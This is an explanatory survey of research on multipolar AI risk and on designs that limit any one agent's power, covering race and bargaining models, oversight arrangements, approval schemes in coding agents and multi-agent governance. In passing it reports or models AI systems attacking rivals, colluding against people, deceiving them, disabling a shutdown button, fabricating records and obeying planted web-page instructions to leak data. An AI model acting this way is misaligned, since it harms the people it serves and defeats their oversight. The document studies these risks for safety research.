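Whether several AI systems are safer than one depends on how many aligned systems people need as allies. If each system independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, ten systems have a 65% chance of including at least one that is aligned, a 26% chance of including at least two, and a 7% chance of including at least three. Ten systems are therefore safer than one if people need only one or two allies, but more dangerous if they need three. In a population of thousands, almost exactly a tenth will be aligned, so people's safety depends on whether a tenth is enough.

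Alignment may not be independent either. If all ten systems run on the same model, they may all be aligned or all misaligned, and the odds go back to one in ten.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call their conclusion tentative, mainly because of the fourth premise. People could become casualties of a long war between AI systems, and if such a war is likely enough, gambling on a single system might be safer.

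### Whether several would stay several

The first superintelligence would have a reason to disable its rivals before they could interfere with its plans. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this as a race. The leader needs some time to prepare an attack (AT). Its rival starts later by a lag (LT) and then needs time to prepare a defence (DT). The outcome is unipolar if

AT < LT + DT

If a rival system is 15 days behind the leader, an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 3, the rival is safe on day 18 and both survive. If the rival is 60 days behind and an attack takes only 6, the leader wins before the rival becomes capable. The time a system needs to become capable doesn't affect these outcomes, because it is the same for both.

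Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suspect that attacks will be quick compared with both defences and lags, so the outcome they consider safer may also be less likely. They draw on cybersecurity research, where attackers seem to have the advantage when both sides spend little. If a system has many flaws and each side finds one, the defender is safe only when both find the same one. The advantage may pass to the defender once it spends enough to find nearly all the flaws.

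A system that could win might still choose not to attack. In fuller versions of the model, each AI weighs the value of winning against what it would lose if the attack failed. If it would lose nothing, any chance of success is reason enough to try. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has more reason to defend, since a stronger rival may already be preparing to strike. Extra rivals also discourage attack, because the attacker has to beat every one of them. If it has an independent 90% chance against each, its chance of beating all five is 59% when there are five rivals.

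These versions suggest ways to keep an outcome multipolar, such as making failed attacks more damaging to the attacker or keeping AI systems unsure of their rivals' abilities. This uncertainty helps only because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein exclude bargaining from the model, since a leader could accept concessions and attack anyway.

Others doubt that any such balance could last. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd argues that once many people control AI that can improve itself, whoever attacks first probably wins, by hiding while their AI rapidly gets stronger. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* argues that if several nations gained a decisive advantage at different times, it is implausible that none of them would use it to entrench their influence. Both arguments assume that a lead can become decisive before anyone else reacts, which in the race model means a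 short attack time or a long lag.

### Rivals with people in between

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) points out that rivalry could also lead one of two misaligned systems to move against humans early, to gain resources its competitor wants. The two might also collude against humans. People could try to play them off against each other, but the paper describes such interactions as too complex to formalise easily. Today's agents have engaged in sabotage, made truces and formed cartels under fairly similar conditions, so there is little basis for ruling out either war or collusion.

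The economist Thompson (2025) is more hopeful about rivalry in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*. Thompson assumes that each superintelligence doesn't care about people and is too strong for any government to punish, but wants what people produce. If one takes everything, people move part of their production to a rival's territory.

Suppose an AI can take 100 once and then only 20 a year because people have left, or take 60 every year. (These numbers are invented.) If a payoff next year is worth a fraction δ of the same payoff now, holding back is better when

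δ ≥ (100 − 60) / (100 − 20) = 0.5

A reasonably patient AI therefore leaves people enough that they stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft", a fair name because people get nothing in return for the 60. They avoid catastrophe but have no say in how the AI uses its power.

If the superintelligences collude, or one of them dominates, people have nowhere to go. Even then, an AI that takes everything will have less to take next year, because people lose the means or the incentive to produce. The condition for restraint has the same form as before, so in this model patience is the main thing preventing total plunder. When the local AI is impatient, a rival helps if it takes less, because people can flee to it.

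Thompson expects superintelligences to be patient because they have no natural lifespan. By this reasoning, training AI to care only about the short term could backfire, although some researchers have proposed it as a way to make AI seek less power.

### The case for concentrated control

The AI systems in these models have goals of their own. If developers instead manage to build superintelligence that obeys its owners, the question becomes how many people should own it. Herd and the pseudonymous writer cousin_it debated this in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*. Both would prefer no superintelligence, or one that acts on good values instead of orders, to an obedient one.

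Herd argues that powerful AI would be less dangerous with one owner, or a small group of owners, than with many. Any owner of an AI that can design new weapons and better AI could cause a catastrophe, and each additional developer makes it more likely that someone builds a misaligned system by accident. Preventing catastrophe with many owners would require either defences that work against every kind of weapon or surveillance close enough to stop anyone from building weapons. Such surveillance would concentrate power in whoever ran it.

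Centralised development also has less dramatic advantages. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay mostly about the dangers of concentration, grants that decentralised development may make it harder to coordinate on high safety standards. Competing developers also have a reason to rush.

Herd also argues, more unusually, that secure power would make most people who hold it better people. Past rulers feared rivals, but the owner of an obedient superintelligence would have none, could be generous while giving up almost nothing, and could ask for honest advice. Herd still puts the chance of a truly horrible person being in charge at 1% to 10% among those most likely to gain control.

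In reply, cousin_it argues that subjects have usually fared worse when power was less accountable. King Leopold II of Belgium, for example, treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly. An owner who didn't need people's labour might neglect them or replace them with creatures he liked better. He could also choose an AI that flatters him and lose touch with reality, with nobody able to correct him.

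Herd's claim about secure power can't be tested because no one has ever had such power, and Herd admits to being very unsure. Even if the claim is right about most people, one bad choice of owner could be permanent. A well-meaning owner could also make a terrible mistake, and other people wouldn't have the authority to stop it or an independent AI to help them see it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how AI could remove existing checks on power. A leader with a workforce of loyal AI systems doesn't need the cooperation of officials and soldiers who might refuse.

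But cousin_it is less convincing on weapons. cousin_it thinks someone else's AI could cure a virus made in a basement, because defensive technology advances too. That works only if the other person notices the virus and finishes the cure in time. As in the race between superintelligences, the outcome depends on attack, lag and defence, and defence isn't guaranteed to succeed against every weapon.

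As Herd observes, the two positions are compatible, because one warns against handing AI to an elite and the other against giving everyone an AI capable of taking over the world. Many options lie between those extremes. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* considers it very unclear whether merging Western efforts to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at any task) would be good, but tentatively guesses that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* leans towards a single project run by several countries, though it also counts concentration of power among the main risks of such a project.

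### When people have little left to trade

Thompson's result depends on superintelligences wanting what people make. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) examines what happens as superintelligences stop needing it. Mutualism is biologists' term for a relationship that benefits both partners, and many people hope humans and AI will have one because each will need the other.

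In the basic model, humanity and an AI bargain over a fixed stock of resources. Five quantities matter most:

- the AI's independence, θ, which is the fraction of its full output it could produce without people
- the AI's cost of conflict, or how much of that output it would lose if bargaining failed
- people's cost of conflict, or how much of their pre-AI welfare they would lose
- the AI's bargaining power, which covers advantages such as patience and speed
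- the AI's care, or how much weight it gives to human welfare compared with its own goal

An AI that doesn't care about people will pay them at most what their cooperation adds to its output, a fraction 1 − θ of the resources. If people need a share *h* to be as well off as they were before AI, and conflict costs the AI nothing, trade can leave both sides better off only if

1 − θ > *h*

(People must also get enough to stay able to work, which is usually a smaller share.) *h* can be well below 1, because AI makes resources go further. In Mohseni's main example it is a third, so trade can benefit people only while the AI's independence is below two thirds. The AI's capability doesn't appear in the condition, because an AI that becomes a thousand times more productive gains a thousand times more from cooperating and can also produce that much more alone.

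If people can damage the AI in a conflict, they can demand more. The condition then becomes 1 − θ + γ > *h*, where γ is the AI's loss from conflict as a fraction of its output. But damage equal to 10% of the AI's output today will equal only 1% once its output has grown tenfold.

Even if a good deal exists, people may not get it, because bargaining guarantees them only their fallback. If conflict would cost them half their welfare, they may have to accept a deal that leaves them far worse off than before AI. Mohseni follows one path on which all these quantities shift in the AI's favour, while its care and its own cost of conflict stay at zero. Solving the model at four points along that path gives the following human payoffs, compared with 0.63 before AI:

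| Point on the path | AI's independence | People's loss in a conflict | AI's bargaining power | Human payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 20% | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| 0.27 | 0.34 | 40% | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| 0.63 | 0.67 | 67% | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 95% | 1.00 | 0.03 |

At first people do much better than they did before AI, but this advantage is gone at 0.27. Deals that would benefit both sides still exist until 0.63, but people don't get them because the AI has become too strong a bargainer.

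From then on, people stay above their old standard of living only if the AI cares about them. When the AI is fully independent and has all the bargaining power, the care it needs is

*k* / (*k* + *m*)

where *k* is what the AI's own goal gains from a little more of the resources, and *m* is what people gain from the same amount when they are just at their old standard. With Mohseni's numbers *m* is about 1.1, so the AI needs care of about 0.90 when *k* is 10 and 0.999 when *k* is 1,000, on a scale where 1 means caring only about people. (The exact figures depend on the units for each side's welfare.)

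This demand for near-perfect care assumes that the AI's goal is insatiable, so that *k* grows without limit. Of the 16,384 combinations of settings Mohseni tried, 42% required care of at least 0.9 if the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, and none did otherwise. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities, but they suggest that living with an AI would be much easier if its goal could be satisfied.

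An AI that doesn't need people might also leave them alone. Mohseni accepts that people would then keep what they had, but doubts that an AI with an open-ended goal would leave them their land and energy. It could outbid people for these without attacking anyone. Nobody attacked the horses and mules in the United States, but most disappeared after tractors and cars replaced them.

The model assumes that AI grows more independent as it grows more capable. If new tasks that need people keep appearing, trade could continue to benefit them. Mohseni's results are also compatible with Thompson's, because Thompson asks whether people avoid catastrophe and Mohseni asks whether they are better off than before AI. People who hand over most of what they produce could survive indefinitely and still be worse off.

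### What a second AI would change

Mohseni considers rival AIs that bid for people's cooperation. Competition raises the human share to 1 − θ, the full value of that cooperation, but no further. Mohseni didn't run the path with rivals, but combining the two results suggests that at 0.27 on the path, people would get about 66% of the resources instead of 33%, and a payoff of 0.86 instead of 0.63. They would drop below their old standard at 0.63 on the path instead of 0.27. A second AI would therefore more than double the part of the path on which people benefit, because it takes away the first one's bargaining advantage, but it can't make people useful again once neither AI needs them.

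The delay also depends on real competition between the AIs and on unity among people. Copies of one model, or systems from one developer, may bargain as a single party. If several groups of people can supply the same thing, they undercut one another until each gets only its fallback. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls the chips and other inputs the AI depends on. This elite does better than before AI until the AI's independence passes 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about anyone. To do better than before, everyone else needs the AI's care to reach 0.81 when its independence is only 0.5. This gap comes from the assumption that they bargain from a weaker position.

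The model also gives reason to doubt that a tenth of the superintelligences could look after people. With the numbers from Mohseni's main path, even if those systems gave people all of their own resources, people would have a tenth of the total and a payoff of 0.26, compared with 0.63 before AI. Giving resources away also slows an AI's growth. If AIs that keep more resources spread faster, misaligned ones take over unless monitors catch and punish them often enough.

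Suppose aligned AIs leave people a third of their resources, and monitors catch 90% of misaligned AIs and take half of what they have. Misaligned AIs then lose 45% of their resources on average, more than the third that aligned AIs give up, so they die out. But if the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, they become less reliable as misalignment spreads. By Mohseni's formula, misaligned AIs then outcompete aligned ones once they make up more than about 26% of the population, and in the thought experiment they make up 90%.

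A balance among AI systems means that none of them can destroy or control the others. A balance between AI systems and people would require people to be able to refuse, punish or correct the systems. AI systems can balance one another without people having any of these powers. The European powers were also rivals when Leopold II ruled the Congo, but for over twenty years their rivalry did little to protect the Congolese.

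A second AI could help more directly by threatening to retaliate if the first harmed people. That threat would keep pace with the first AI's growing power, unlike anything people could do themselves. But the second AI would have to be willing to fight on people's behalf, and a selfish one would do so only while it benefited from them. Mohseni similarly argues that if laws outlasted human leverage, they would depend on whether the AI enforcing them cared about people.

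People have the most leverage early on, when they can still halt development. In Mohseni's model, they halt it if they expect later terms to be worse than the present ones, even when both sides would gain from continuing on better terms. A binding promise from the AI would solve this, but a promise is hard to enforce against a party that may later outwit the enforcer. A rule of halting any highly capable AI gives even an aligned AI a reason to hide its abilities.

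Several AIs are also harder to halt than one, because people have to stop all of them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that adding more AI projects makes people less likely to agree not to build dangerous systems, and makes existing ones harder to find and disable. They are therefore unsure whether encouraging more projects would make people safer overall, even though it makes a multipolar outcome more likely.

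## Design methods that limit the power of any one agent

People may be unable to stop a superintelligence, but developers who build a team of agents today can still decide how much any one of them can do. They can train agents to depend less on one another, or divide decisions so that several agents must fail before anything goes wrong. They can also assign rule-making and judging to different parties. A more ambitious proposal is to give an agent the goal of keeping people powerful.

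### A price on depending on others

Most training for cooperative agents rewards only what the team achieves. Li and Dennis describe a group of agents that can make a product either by having each agent do every step itself or by forming an assembly line. The assembly line is faster because agents specialise and work in batches, but production stops if any one of them fails. Agents rewarded only for output will choose the assembly line despite this risk.

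Power regularisation charges them for that risk. Each agent maximises

task reward − λ × (other agents' power over it)

Power here means adversarial power, the loss another agent could cause an agent by acting against it for one step. The designer chooses the weight λ. With more than two agents, Li and Dennis use the average power of the others.

Their game with a risky and a safe option, which they call the Attack-Defense game, shows the trade-off. The risky option, X, earns 3 but exposes the agent to a loss of 3. The safe option, Y, earns 2 and exposes it to none. Under the new objective,

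value of X = 3 − 3λ

value of Y = 2

X and Y are equally good when λ is one third, and Y is better when λ is higher. The agent accepts the risk of X when λ is 0.25, because X is then worth 2.25, but chooses the safer Y when λ is 0.5, because X is then worth only 1.5.

The weight λ can also be read as the probability that the other player attacks. X then earns 3 with probability 1 − λ and nothing otherwise, which averages 3 − 3λ. A designer who sets λ to one third therefore tells the agent to behave as if its partner attacked one time in three.

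Li and Dennis use this equivalence to prove that, for any weight, a finite game has an equilibrium in which every agent makes the best trade-off given what the others do. Nash's theorem doesn't apply directly, because the penalty depends on the agents' whole strategies. So they construct an ordinary game in which a saboteur sometimes takes over another agent for one step, and look for an equilibrium there. The match is exact in a one-step game but looser in longer games, because the saboteur takes over at most once while the penalty applies at every step.

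The penalty also has to apply in situations that arise only after something has gone wrong. If it applied only at the start, one agent's failure would remove the others' reason for caution, and they would go back to assembly lines even though they had just seen that another agent could fail.

### Training with a saboteur

Li and Dennis tried two training methods. Sample Based Power Regularization (SBPR) sabotages the partner's action with probability λ at each training step, so the agent learns from the damage. Power Regularization via Intrinsic Motivation (PRIM) calculates how much harm a saboteur could have done at each step and subtracts λ times that amount from the reward. PRIM needs a simulator that can be rewound to test a different action.

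They tested both in a kitchen based on the video game Overcooked. One agent can reach only onions and the other only tomatoes, and a soup needs three of the same ingredient. Each agent has a distant pot of its own, and they share a closer one. In the time available, they can make nine soups if one uses the shared pot and eight if both use their own. But the agent using the shared pot is vulnerable, because its partner could add the wrong ingredient, which neither agent can remove.

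With λ at 0.25, the results were as follows:

| Training | Task reward | Power over agent 0 | Power over agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| SBPR | 94.2 | 118 | 71 |
| PRIM | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |

PRIM gave up a tenth of the reward and cut each agent's exposure by about 60%.

In a more dangerous version, the ingredients were chemicals, and mixing them caused an explosion with a 100,000-point penalty. Li and Dennis set λ to 0.0001. PRIM again lost about a tenth of the reward, and it reduced the power over each agent from six figures to under 140. SBPR left the agents about as exposed as ordinary training did. At that value of λ, sabotage occurred in only about 1% of practice rounds, so the agents rarely saw the explosion they should avoid. When the researchers replaced the learned saboteur with one that always interfered with whatever was in front of it, SBPR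 avoided the danger but lost over a third of the reward.

Averaging over colleagues is a weakness in larger teams because it can hide an agent's dependence on one colleague. If each of an agent's nine colleagues could cause it a loss of 1, its average exposure is 1. The average is still 1 if one colleague could cause a loss of 9 and the rest none, although the agent then has the single point of failure that the method was meant to prevent. Penalising the largest loss would separate the two cases. Li and Dennis leave the choice of formula open.

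In *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025) train teams of agents to handle rare disasters. A component of their system learns when a failure would do the most damage and makes an agent malfunction at those moments, so training doesn't depend on such failures happening by chance. This method made teams more robust in simulated traffic, foraging and combat.

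### What researchers have tried with language models

Nobody appears to have trained language-model agents on Li and Dennis's objective. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) measures such agents' power but doesn't limit it. Two other projects use different means to limit what an agent can do.

*Agent Q-Mix* (2026) trains a team of agents to choose who communicates with whom. The researchers replaced one of three agents with one that deliberately gave wrong answers to exam questions. Accuracy fell by 2.86 percentage points, compared with 8.57 to 10 points for three rival systems. The researchers think the team learned to route its communication around an unreliable member. The percentages would fit a test of only 70 questions, which would mean two extra wrong answers for Agent Q-Mix and six or seven for the rival systems.

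*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) limits the tools available to a single agent. Its filter predicts the situation each action will lead to, then hides any tool that could cause irreversible harm in that situation. For example, an agent that needs to let traffic through a firewall might switch the firewall off. If the tool for switching it off is hidden, the agent opens just the ports it needs. As a last resort, the filter blocks an action.

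In one set of simulated tasks, the filter raised GPT-4o's safety score from 0.42 to 0.99 and lowered its usefulness score from 0.25 to 0.22. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safety score rose from 0.63 to 0.94, but its usefulness fell from 0.54 to 0.42. Both models are old, and the filter is a small language model that can make wrong predictions. The experiment also provides little evidence about teams of agents, since removing one agent's dangerous tools doesn't help if it can ask another agent to use them.

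### Arranging decisions so that agents check one another

Power regularisation makes each agent less exposed to the others' failures. Mohsen and Naumov (*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, 2026) look for arrangements in which several agents could each prevent the same disaster. They call an agent responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point, it had a strategy that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did. A system has *k*-oversight if every possible harmful outcome has at least *k* responsible agents.

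Responsibility in this sense can disappear in a group. Suppose three factories stand among three lakes, with each factory next to two lakes, and each must dump one load of pollutant into a neighbouring lake. Two loads in the same lake kill its fish. If the factories choose simultaneously, none of them can guarantee that all the fish survive, because the other two always share a lake and could both pollute it, so no factory is responsible when fish die.

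In a larger version, six factories take turns, each lake has four factories next to it, and the fish die only if all four dump there. One AI agent, Pink, decides for the first three factories, and another, Purple, decides for the last three. Pink can protect the fish by putting one load in each lake. Only two of Purple's factories can reach any given lake, so no lake can get more than three loads. Purple can protect the fish in the same way, whatever Pink has done. The fish die only if both agents fail, so the arrangement has two-oversight.

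Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any division of the decisions gives *k*-oversight, some division among just *k* agents does too. To find this division, they calculate the fewest mistakes that would make harm unavoidable from each position. Each time this number falls, a different agent takes charge. A single decision can lower the number by at most one, so harm can't occur until every agent has made a mistake while in charge.

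Applied to the six factories, this procedure gives an even better result than the two-oversight in Mohsen and Naumov's example. Three mistakes separate the start from disaster:

1. choosing lakes so that two of the first three loads must share one
2. adding a third load to that lake
3. adding a fourth

If a different agent is in charge at each stage, all three have to fail.

This also shows why withstanding *k* colluding agents requires oversight of degree *k* + 1. With two-oversight, two conspirators might be the only agents that could have saved the fish, but three-oversight ensures that at least one agent outside the conspiracy can prevent the harm alone. That agent doesn't need to know who is conspiring, or even that anyone is, because its strategy works whatever the others do.

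The guarantee holds only if someone defines harm exactly and maps every decision that could lead to it. The algorithm runs quickly relative to the size of that map, but the map can be enormous for a long task. The agents must also take turns and know the current position, and an honest agent that misjudges its move does as much damage as a conspirator.

### Who has to agree in real coding agents

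Developers already require more than one party to approve some actions by coding agents. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works in OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode. For each of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading stored passwords, they identified the smallest group of participants, human or AI, that could cause it.

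Codex has two modes in which a person or another model must approve certain actions. In these modes, the main agent could bring about 318 of the outcomes alone and another 279 with approval. In Full Access mode, it could bring about all 599 alone. Full Access mode added only two outcomes, so its main effect was to remove the need for approval.

Restricting an agent's tools may not limit its power if the remaining tools can do the same things. OpenCode's planning mode stops the main agent from using the file editor but leaves it the command line, which can also change files. A single participant could still bring about the same 537 outcomes as in the normal mode. Gemini's planning mode removed the command line as well, which cut the number of possible outcomes from 552 to 76.

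Adding agents may not limit the power of any one agent. An agent that can create assistants with its own permissions adds participants without increasing the number that must agree to an action. Chen and colleagues call this replicating authority, as opposed to separating it. It is less safe than having no assistants, because each copy is another agent that may fail while holding the same permissions.

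Even a genuine requirement for two approvals can fail. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) warns that if agents can approve one another's requests, they can in effect approve their own. One of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face treated a peer's "GO" as authorisation even though that peer had no authority to give it.

### Separating rule-making, action and judgement

Governments divide power by function as well as among many people. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) argues that agent systems also need to divide power by function, because at present the same agents often plan the work, carry it out and judge the result. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) develops the idea for economies in which agents belong to many owners and no company can set the rules for all of them.

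In one design, agents propose and vote on the rules for each task. The rules are smart contracts, programs on a public blockchain that run automatically and that anyone can read. Ordinary software then does the work within those contracts. People judge the results, and a record links every agent to a human owner, who bears the penalties.

Agents can decide what work to do but not how the system evaluates them. People set the reputation formula, the minimum deposits and the thresholds for freezing an agent's work, and no agent can change the founding rules. If the human judges ignore a warning, the software automatically freezes suspicious work.

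Ruan and Zhang describe a pre-registered experiment in which 50 to 1,000 agents share a limited pool of resources. Ruan's earlier paper uses a case study of cross-border payments to explain how the parts of the design should fit together, but doesn't measure how well they work. The closest evidence Ruan and Zhang cite comes from other commons experiments. People achieved 37% of the possible gains without communication and 97% to 100% when they could talk repeatedly and impose penalties they had chosen. In a replication with language models, agents achieved 100% with agreements and penalties but failed when they could only talk. These results support enforceable rules but don't test whether separate branches should make and judge them. Ruan and Zhang both work for the NetX Foundation, whose token is part of Ruan's design, so independent tests would be particularly useful.

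Cartels are a clear counterexample to the central claim that an economy will do what people want if every agent answers to its owner and most owners are reasonable. A cartel serves the selling agents' owners at the buyers' expense. Under this design, those agents could publicly vote for a minimum price. The contract would be readable and properly approved, and only a founding rule against price fixing would stop it.

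Public records also help only if somebody reads them. A system of 1,000 pieces of software with ten connections each would have 10,000 connections to inspect, and Ruan and Zhang accept that nobody can check that many by hand. Their design relies on built-in clerk agents that register members, run debates, brief the voters and translate agreements into code. The clerks can't vote, but one that mistranslates an agreement could change its effect, much as hidden orchestrators rewrote their teams' messages. The clerks aren't elected, and Ruan and Zhang leave changing that to future work.

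### An agent that tries to keep people powerful

An agent's goal could also be to protect other parties' power. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham design such a goal for a single AI system. The system considers all the things people might want and tries to keep as many as possible within their reach, without trying to guess which ones they actually want.

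For each possible goal, the robot estimates the probability *V* that a person would achieve it if they tried. The estimate allows for human error and for what the person expects others to do. The person's score is

*X* = sum of *V*² over all possible goals

Squaring the probabilities gives a higher score to someone who can reliably bring about a chosen outcome. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes scores 1² + 1² = 2. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, can reach each outcome with probability 1/2 and scores 4 × (1/2)² = 1.

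The robot then combines the scores of everyone affected. Leaving out an exponent that evens power out over time, its reward at each moment is

−(1/*X*₁ + 1/*X*₂ + …)

This formula favours people with few options. If one person has a score of 2 and another has 8, a third option for the first person raises the reward by 0.167, while a ninth option for the second raises it by only 0.014.

Heitzig and Potham chose the formula partly to protect a person's last real choice. Reducing someone from two options to one lowers the score by 0.5, and no gain to one other person who already has at least two options can offset that. But the combined gains of several people can. Raising two others from two options to eight adds 0.75, so the robot would take away the first person's choice to achieve it.

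Finally, the robot adds up these rewards over time and chooses actions that score well, with some randomness. The randomness is deliberate, because an agent that pursued the measure as hard as possible could do more damage if the measure left out something important about power.

### One locked door

Heitzig and Potham tested the method in a small grid with one person, one robot and a locked door. The robot wasn't told that the person wanted to reach a square on the other side. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

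The robot opened the door without being told to, but an experiment with one person on a grid can't show how it would divide power between people. The other predictions come from calculations in simplified situations, and some are encouraging. A robot serving a patient person who makes errors 10% of the time would ask for confirmation twice before obeying. It would also make binding promises about its own behaviour, because people can achieve more if they know what it will do.

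One worrying prediction is that the robot may deceive people. Suppose two people can each cooperate or defect. In either equilibrium, one cooperates and achieves their goals with probability 1/3, while the other defects and achieves theirs with probability 1. If the robot convinces each person that the other will defect, both cooperate and each succeeds with probability 3/4, which gives the robot a higher reward.

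The robot can also end up with more power than the people it serves. In one example, it opens boxes of switches, and most of the switches have labels that only it can read. It gives people the switches they can use and keeps the rest, because handing those over too would delay opening the next box.

Whether the robot would let a person switch it off depends on how useful it is to them. In one calculation, a person scores 100 with the robot's help, and at each step there is a 1% chance that they pause it and a 1% chance that they destroy it, provided the buttons work. The robot would disable the pause button only if the person's score without it were about 1 or less, but it would disable the destroy button whatever that score was. Even if the chance of destruction fell to 0.1%, it would leave the destroy button working only if the person would still score at least 92 without it. People who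 depend heavily on the robot would therefore have the least control over it.

Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume that it might start acting at random or even against people. It would then have a reason not to make people dependent on it. This is close to Li and Dennis's approach, in which agents prepare for a saboteur, except that here the robot treats itself as the possible saboteur.

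### Collusion, shared weaknesses and cost

The four methods fail under different conditions:

| Method | Hidden collusion | Shared weaknesses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power regularisation | Misses groups whose members are harmless alone | Prepares for one failure at a time | A tenth of the reward in the kitchen |
| Peer oversight | Withstands *k* conspirators with (*k* + 1)-oversight | Fails if all the checking agents make the same mistake | Someone must map every decision |
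| Separation of powers | Votes are public, but agents can still adopt harmful rules | One model may write the rules and translate them into code | Time spent on voting, records and review |
| Maximising human power | Doesn't model collusion between AI systems | A wrong model of people affects every decision | Repeated confirmation and some random actions |

Extending power regularisation to groups would take a lot of computation. An agent with nine colleagues would have to consider 36 possible pairs of attackers and 84 possible trios. Peer oversight avoids this search because it only requires enough agents that can each prevent the harm. But a designer has to decide in advance how many conspirators to allow for, and if the agents are copies of one model, it may be safest to assume that all of them could act together.

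Copies don't even need to conspire, since they tend to make the same choices. The measure that Chen and colleagues use gives Codex the same score whether a person or another model approves an action, because both count as one more participant. An argument that misleads the main agent is probably more likely to mislead a similar model than a person who can see what is at stake. (A person who approves hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them, however.)

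Agents that receive the same faulty information can also fail together, whatever models they run on. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) tested how teams cope with corrupted or lost messages. Flat teams still completed 53.0% of their tasks, while hierarchies and chains completed about 3%. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) found that hierarchies coped better than flat teams when individual agents made errors. Hierarchies lost 5.5 percentage points, compared with 10.5 for flat teams and 23.7 for chains.

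The two studies' results may differ because their designs gave information different numbers of independent routes. In the older study, the agent at the top of the hierarchy saw several versions of each answer and could compare them. In the newer one, the hierarchy had only one route for the evidence, while the flat team had a second route that already carried it when the fault occurred. The second route didn't reduce unnoticed failures, however. These made up about 17% of runs under each of the three structures, counting only runs where the researchers could check for detection. The flat teams' advantage came from avoiding failures that would have been noticed anyway.

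The methods also differ in how much they rely on the agent's motives. Power regularisation and the goal of maximising human power work through training, so they offer little protection if that training fails. Requiring approval and withholding tools restrict an agent regardless of its motives, unless it finds a way around them.

In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose restricting every agent in this way, including the orchestrator, because an orchestrator with access to everything would recreate the single powerful system that the team of agents was meant to replace. They accept that such teams will be less generally capable for the same amount of computing. They also warn of collusion and of participants gaining control of the institutions that regulate them.

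One example is an office assistant that can read private data, browse untrusted websites and send messages to anyone. A malicious web page could contain instructions that make it send the private data to an attacker. If these abilities are split among three agents, the agent that reads the page has no private data to send. But if the agents can pass anything to one another, the page's instructions can reach the agent with the data, and the data can reach the agent that sends messages. The developer therefore has to restrict what the agents can pass to one another as well as what each one can do.

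## Rules and institutions for interacting agents

A developer can restrict what agents pass to one another only if it controls all of them. Suppose instead that twenty companies each run one agent, and each agent sends 6 requests a second to the same server, which fails above 100. Together they send 120, so the server fails. Removing any one agent would still leave 114, so each company can truthfully say that the server would have failed without its agent. Each company also sees only its own 6 requests a second, which look harmless.

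Rules for agents with different owners have to deal with harm like this, which no single party caused and no owner could foresee. They also have to work when nobody has the authority to switch all the agents off.

### How control weakens from tier to tier

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, work out who can act in such cases. They sort deployments into three tiers, according to the least governance that any two interacting agents share. The Australian government commissioned and published the report, but publishing it doesn't commit the government to any action.

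| Tier | Who can act | Main controls | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation runs every agent | That organisation | Fixed formats for messages, full logs, permissions that narrow with each delegation, shutdowns that reach sub-agents, tests of the whole system | Little in principle, though methods for testing whole systems are immature |
| Several organisations share a set of rules | Each organisation for its own agents, and the shared framework for what passes between them | Agreed definitions, signed records, joint tests, cooling-off periods, monitoring of the whole market | The inside of other members' agents, and anything already handed over |
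| Open settings | Each organisation for its own agents, and volunteers for the rest | Distrust of every unknown agent, narrow tasks and tools, spending limits, voluntary identity standards | Unknown agents and the infrastructure they share |

Full authority doesn't prevent every failure. Reid and colleagues describe four agents organising an event in mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment. One of them, running on OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to find the list, created an empty file with a suitable name, and the group took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days while humans kept telling them there was no list. The agents ran on models from different companies, so variety alone didn't prevent the mistake. A label showing who had made the file, and on what evidence, might have prevented it.

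Mistakes are harder to undo in the second tier. In one of the report's examples, a company mistakenly sets its purchasing agent's spending limit at $20,000 instead of $10,000, then corrects it. But the agent checked its limit only at the start of a negotiation that lasted several days, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Within one company, a manager could cancel the order, but here the supplier may already have shipped the goods, so the buyer needs a cooling-off period that only the marketplace can provide.

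In the third tier, an organisation can give its agent such narrow tasks and tools that a hostile stranger can't do much with it. Or it can let the agent act freely and rely on voluntary standards to identify trustworthy partners. Reid and colleagues call the second approach polycentric governance, meaning that several independent authorities operate in the same domain. Most of the infrastructure for this approach is immature.

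They treat the tier as the organisation's choice, but customers can change it. A company that builds a help desk for people moves into the third tier as soon as customers start sending their own agents, even if the company doesn't know they are doing so.

### Identity and records

Most of these controls depend on knowing whose agent did what. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) would make this a condition for entering a market of agents. They worry that general intelligence may first appear in a network of specialised agents, none of which has it alone. They would add layers of safeguards to such a network, from entry tests to insurance, reasoning that the layers will protect people if they don't all fail for the same reason. Many of these safeguards are still proposals.

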